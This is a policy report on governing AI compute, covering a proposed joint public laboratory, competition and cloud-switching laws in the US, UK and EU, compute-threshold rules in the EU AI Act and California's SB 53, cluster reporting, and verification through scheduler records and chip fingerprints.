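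So a group of rich countries could afford to enter the field. Staying in it would be harder, because the cost of the leading private machines has been doubling every year and the laboratory would need new money from its members each time to keep up. The EU's own initiative, RAISE, launched in November 2025 with €107 million for its pilot phase, about 0.3% of the think tank's figure. It is a "virtual institute" for AI in science that officials have compared to CERN.

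A serious objection to a joint laboratory is that it could take too long to set up. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first circulated a beam in 2008. Delay matters more in AI, where a laboratory that took even four years to open would start several generations of chips behind. The gigafactory competition suggests how this could happen, because it has been delayed even though it only has to choose builders and agree to buy computing time from them. Countries negotiating a joint laboratory would also have to settle its location, its management and each country's share of the contracts. They could save time by renting a large cluster first and building their own later, but they would depend on a private supplier in the early years.

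A public laboratory might also struggle to attract staff. Particle physicists go to CERN because no company has a comparable collider, but AI researchers can already find larger machines at private companies, which often pay them partly in shares. The laboratory could offer the freedom to publish and a mission many researchers would prefer, and it wouldn't need thousands of them. But it would need some of the few people who have run very large training jobs, so it would probably have to abandon government pay scales.

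The hardest disagreement is over what the laboratory is for. A laboratory meant to help European industry should give companies capable models quickly, while one meant for science should publish its methods and let outsiders repeat its work. A laboratory devoted to safety might do neither, because it could need to keep dangerous models secret and delay training when tests go badly. Some proposals go further and would have one international laboratory do all the most advanced training, with private companies forbidden to compete. That would require the United States and China to agree, and a way to detect violations.

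These purposes call for different amounts of compute. A laboratory that studies why training produces certain behaviours could learn a lot from many medium-sized runs without matching the largest private model. The 4,096 chips that India gave to Sarvam would be a reasonable start. A laboratory meant to replace the leading private suppliers would need a fleet as large as theirs. A government that promises to replace those suppliers but pays only for a research laboratory will disappoint its supporters.

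## Which laws reach privately held compute?

A government that cannot match private fleets can still regulate them. It may use competition and cloud laws to help start-ups, universities and rival developers rent accelerators on fair terms. It may also use AI safety rules and export controls to find out who is training very large models, and sometimes to stop them. Few of these laws fit a fleet that one company schedules as a single pool.

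### The American study of cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and can order companies to hand over internal documents for a study. In January 2024 it used this power to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), offers a rare official view of how cloud companies allocate scarce GPUs.

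Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in the AI developer it partnered with, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract, for example, reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Some contracts also restricted the use of other clouds. Changing supplier takes a long time even without such restrictions. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later.

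The documents also include one cloud company's complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. In 2023 one of the companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many GPUs for short periods but could not sign long contracts. FTC staff suggest that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access. Their evidence shows a shortage and a preference for large, committed customers, but it does not show that a company deliberately deprived its partner's rivals of GPUs.

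The study directly covers accelerators, but it contains no remedy, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. To change a contract, the FTC would have to bring a case and prove harm to competition. It could then seek an order against exclusive terms or, if an investment was itself unlawful, an order requiring the investor to sell its stake.

The FTC's interest in doing so is uncertain. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported the report only in part, and three days later he became the agency's chairman. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered the report's significance under the new administration unclear. Meanwhile, some of the ties have loosened because both developers now also rent from other companies.

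### Britain's cloud investigation

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further and formally found, in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), that competition was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

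The CMA identified three obstacles to competition between cloud companies. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. Their services have different features and interfaces, so programs written for one cloud may need changes to run on another. Microsoft also charges Amazon and Google so much for some of its software, such as Windows Server, that it is often cheaper for customers to run that software on Microsoft's own cloud.

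Accelerators played little part in these findings. The CMA concluded that renting them out was not yet significantly affecting competition in cloud infrastructure, because accelerators do different jobs from ordinary servers and had few customers, mostly AI developers. This conclusion concerns AI's effect on the ordinary cloud market, and the CMA did not conclude that accelerators themselves were easy to rent.

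The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on how they treat customers and rivals. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose a lighter approach, described in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft offered to waive egress fees for customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

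Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the decision sensible and pragmatic in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. The CMA can still return to its formal powers, and in October it told both companies to do more, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began collecting evidence on two technical obstacles in November. One is how clouds manage users' identities and permissions. The other is Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and manages programs across many machines. Making Kubernetes programs easier to move could help a customer run jobs wherever GPUs are available.

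The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Office and its databases. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026). Designation would let it tackle the software prices that put other clouds at a disadvantage, but would not give anyone more accelerators.

### European switching rules and gatekeepers

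The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch cloud providers. A customer can leave on two months' notice, and the provider normally has to complete the move within a further 30 days. Providers may charge customers no more than the cost of the move until 12 January 2027, when switching charges are banned.

These rules cover rented accelerators as well as ordinary servers, but the fee for moving data out is a small part of the cost of AI training. Suppose a start-up wants to move a petabyte of data to another cloud. At 5 cents a gigabyte, the transfer costs $50,000, while renting 1,000 H100s for a month at $2 an hour each costs $1.44 million. Abolishing the fee would save the start-up about 3.5% of one month's rent, and it would help only if the other cloud had GPUs available.

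The Data Act also does not forbid charges for ending a fixed-term contract early. These charges matter more for accelerators than for ordinary servers, because customers often have to reserve accelerators long in advance. The Act cannot make chips interchangeable either. It requires providers of basic infrastructure to help customers get equivalent service elsewhere, but FTC staff point out that programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software work only on Nvidia chips, and that Amazon's Neuron software works only on Amazon's.

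The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts heavier duties on "gatekeepers", which are large digital platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. It allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced two inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are gatekeepers, and a third into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

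The Commission gave a preliminary answer to the first two in June 2026. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it proposed to designate both clouds even though neither meets the DMA's usual numerical tests. It relied on their size, their investment, the difficulty of leaving them, and their AI tools and partnerships, which it called "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Both may have been right at the time, since the CMA expected AI to become more important.

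The Commission had not announced a final decision by the end of November, though two people familiar with the matter expected one within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. Amazon objects that the European market is already competitive and that the Data Act covers interoperability. Microsoft says the Commission is ignoring Google's growth. The two leading clouds together have 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

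The DMA already bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them. This could matter a great deal to AI developers, because FTC staff found that cloud partners could see information such as a developer's revenue, number of customers and future computing needs while building competing models of their own.

The DMA does much less to control who gets GPUs. Its duty to offer fair terms of access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, and its ban on self-preferencing concerns how a gatekeeper ranks products. A designated cloud company could probably still give its own AI laboratory first claim on new GPUs.

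The third inquiry could change that. The Commission has about 18 months from November 2025 to report and could then update the duties for cloud services, according to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*. EU Reporter's *Digital Single Market* (2026) lists interoperability, financial terms and other contract terms as the topics of the expert meetings the Commission scheduled for July 2026, but scarce accelerators were not a separate topic. CNA's sources expect new conditions for Amazon and Microsoft but would not describe them.

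All these measures concern services that companies sell, so they barely affect the accelerators that Google, Meta and xAI use for their own work. Those accelerators made up at least a quarter of the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

### Would forced access waste chips?

A government could force owners to share their accelerators, or to separate their cloud business from their AI laboratory. None of the American, British or European proceedings has led to such an order, and ordinary competition law could support one only in rare cases. In its 1998 *Bronner* ruling, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company has to supply a competitor only if the competitor cannot do without the input, a refusal would eliminate that competitor from the market, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. The US Supreme Court took an even narrower view of the duty to help rivals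 in *Trinko* in 2004. A developer that can rent from several hyperscalers and dozens of smaller clouds would find it hard to pass these tests, even if they all have long queues.

Owners can also argue that forced access or separation would waste chips, because a company that pools demand needs fewer spare GPUs. The earlier example of a company with ten regions gives an idea of how much. If demand in each region varied independently, one pool needed about 110,400 GPUs. If the company had to split into two with five regions each, the two would together need

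2 × (50,000 + 1.64 × 2,000 × √5) ≈ 114,700

That is an increase of 4%, or less than 1% if the correlation between regions is 0.5. A large fleet can therefore lose half its regions and keep most of the benefit of pooling.

Separating a cloud business from an AI laboratory could cost more than this, because it would split up work that peaks at different times. But the laboratory could still rent the cloud company's idle chips every night and return them in the morning, much as Alibaba's departments lend GPUs to each other. Negotiating contracts and keeping a margin for jobs that overrun would use up some of the saving.

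Forced access does not have to leave chips idle either. Suppose a regulator reserves 10% of a fleet for outside researchers, who use their share 70% of the time. If nobody else may use those chips, an average of 3% of the fleet sits idle. If the owner can borrow unused chips and must return them on demand, as teams do under ZTE's scheduler, almost none of that capacity is wasted.

The effect on investment is a more serious problem. Cloud companies build data centres because they expect to decide who uses them and at what price. If regulators set the price, the companies might build less, which would make a shortage worse. The CMA wrote that investment by the largest cloud companies can benefit customers and also deter rivals from entering.

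A rule about the queue would interfere less than a rule about prices. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues for "cloud neutrality" in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, largely in response to practices that lock customers in. For accelerators, neutrality could mean that two customers who pay the same price and accept the same risk of interruption wait under the same rules, even if one is the owner's laboratory. The owner would keep its pool and set its own prices. But outsiders cannot see the queue, so a regulator could enforce this rule only by inspecting the scheduler's records. It would need much the same records to find out who is training large models.

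### Counting operations

Most laws that single out large models do so by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Unless the developer can show that its model is an exception, it has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

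The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they applied it to each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

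Switzerland's Apertus, trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is below both the European and Californian thresholds. The original GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Grok 4, at about 6 × 10²⁶, is above both.

Neither law requires a licence to train a model above its threshold. Developers do the calculation themselves and report to the authorities, so the laws make large training runs more visible without limiting their size. Both laws apply to the model, wherever the chips are. A company that trains in Texas falls under the European rules if it offers the model in Europe. The European Commission therefore has some influence over models trained elsewhere, though it can't easily act against one that never enters the European market.

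A count of operations is an imperfect measure of danger. Better methods can make a smaller training run as capable as an older, larger one, and a trained model can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer. The threshold has to change with the technology, and the AI Act allows the Commission to adjust it.

### Counting a cluster's capacity

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

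The order defined such a cluster as machines that

- are physically located in a single data centre,
- are connected by a network of more than 100 Gbit/s, and
- can together perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

An operation count measures how much work went into one model, and training may take months to reach the threshold. Inspectors can check a cluster's capacity, meaning how fast it could work on any task, before training starts by looking at the building, the power supply and the chip deliveries. A capacity count also lets them identify the cluster's owner, which may be a different company from the model's developer.

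Suppose a developer trains one model for 100 days on four sites with 40,000 H100s each. At 8-bit precision an H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each site has a capacity of

40,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

which is below the order's threshold. The four sites together have 3.2 × 10²⁰, more than three times the threshold. If the job uses 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed, and 40% of the peak, the run performs

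160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations to train the model | 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | Covered; run passes the threshold on day 2 |
| SB 53 | Operations to train the model | 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | Covered; passes it on day 19 |
| 2023 order, training runs | Operations to train the model | 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | Covered; passes it on day 19 |
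| 2023 order, clusters | Operations per second in one data centre | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ at each site | No site covered |
| The same limit for all four sites | Operations per second in the fleet | 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | Covered |

Splitting the job across buildings does not affect how it is treated under rules that count operations, because the total is the same wherever the work happens. Under the cluster rule, the chips were not reportable because they were spread across four buildings, but they would have been if they had all been in one.

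The gap would have mattered less for the largest sites. About 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips together reach 10²⁰ operations a second, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site runs hundreds of thousands. Microsoft would have had to report both Wisconsin and Atlanta. But the government would have received a separate entry for each site, with no indication of whether the two were working on one model.

The US Commerce Department seems to have noticed the problem, because its draft rule of September 2024 left out the condition about a single data centre. The draft still required "data center networking", now at more than 300 Gbit/s, so it was doubtful whether a long-distance link between two sites would count. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted the rule.

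A better definition of a cluster is hard to write. If a regulator treated every site that one company controls as a single cluster, Google's whole fleet would be permanently far above any threshold, and its report would not show what Google was training. The regulator could instead group sites that have fast links between them. Link speed worked as a dividing line when training needed constant, fast exchange between sites, but it has become a weaker guide to what sites can do together because some newer methods need them to synchronise only rarely.

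Capacity reports are still useful for checking developers' own figures. A company that owns a million busy accelerators but declares no large runs should have to explain the discrepancy. The reports work best for identifying which owners to question, with individual runs covered by a rule that counts operations.

### Customers who rent from abroad

Both kinds of rule depend on the authorities knowing who is using the chips. But a cloud company can rent them to a foreign customer, who may be acting for someone else. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules for American cloud companies, similar to those for banks. The companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same, and report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

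The department had not adopted this rule either when Trump revoked the 2023 order. A separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021, authorises the identity checks, so revoking Biden's order did not remove the authority for them. The proposed rule would not have covered American customers. Checks at sign-up would have given investigators a name to start from, but little information about what the customer later did with the chips.

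US export controls on chips leave a related gap because they generally do not treat rental as an export. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to ship its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Malaysia or Texas does not import them.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China will use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because the rule depends on what the company knows, it is hard to enforce without customer checks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to chips in the same way as shipments.

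The department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 went much further than its controls on rented chips, because it restricted foreigners' use of a finished model. To be consistent, the department would have to explain why asking a model a question requires a licence when renting 10,000 GPUs to train a new one usually doesn't.

Controls on remote access also give foreign customers who fear being cut off a reason to rent from non-American companies or support the sovereign projects described earlier. The US government can see less of what happens there. For now the choice of other suppliers is limited, because most of them also use American chips.

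### What scheduler and billing records could show

Companies that run large fleets already keep much of the information regulators would need, in their scheduler records and, if they rent out chips, in their customers' bills.

Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use such information to work out how much computation a customer's job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference, without reading its code or data. A training job occupies a fixed set of closely connected accelerators for weeks and exchanges data among them at regular intervals, while inference rises and falls with users' demand. The researchers suggested that cloud companies should keep these records, verify what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules.

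In the four-site example, a regulator could be fairly confident from the bill alone that the customer had done more than 10²⁶ operations of work. The bill would list 160,000 H100s for 100 days, or 384 million GPU hours. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in that time. The total would fall below 10²⁶ only if they ran at less than about 7% of their peak, and the largest Llama 3 run achieved 38–43%.

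The customer's bill would not prove that all this work went into one model. The customer might have run a hundred experiments, each a hundredth of the size, and none of them would pass the threshold. Scheduler records can distinguish the two cases, because they list each job separately and show when a group of accelerators started together. When a job runs across several sites, these records are also more useful than an inspection of any one building, because a global scheduler keeps a single record of the whole job.

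A cloud company can't supply such records if the developer rents whole clusters and schedules its own jobs. The regulator would then have to get those records from the developer. If the developer rents from several cloud companies, the regulator would also have to add up all their bills to check the records.

Google, Meta and xAI also pose a problem because they own the chips, run the scheduler and train the models, so an outside auditor could not check their records against a separate supplier's bills. The auditor could instead compare the records with electricity use, chip purchases and network traffic. That would make a large omission hard to hide but could miss a smaller one.

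The chips themselves could provide independent evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that accelerators occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the training runs the company has declared. The sample can be small. If 5% of a fleet's chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that 60 chips chosen at random would include none of them is

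0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The inspectors would have to draw the sample from the whole fleet, so they would need a complete list of chips at every site. The chips would have to keep such logs and resist tampering, and a company would have to save enough information about each run to explain the fingerprints. Shavit's paper is a design for a future system, and existing fleets would need new software and probably new hardware to adopt it.

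Scheduler records are available now, but the law does not always reach the company that holds them. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Google owns the chips it uses as a developer, but Anthropic's jobs run largely on chips owned by Amazon, Google and xAI, and the Commission's power to demand information about Anthropic's models applies to Anthropic. To compare a developer's declared total with its suppliers' bills, the EU would need to require cloud companies to keep records of very large jobs and hand them over on request.
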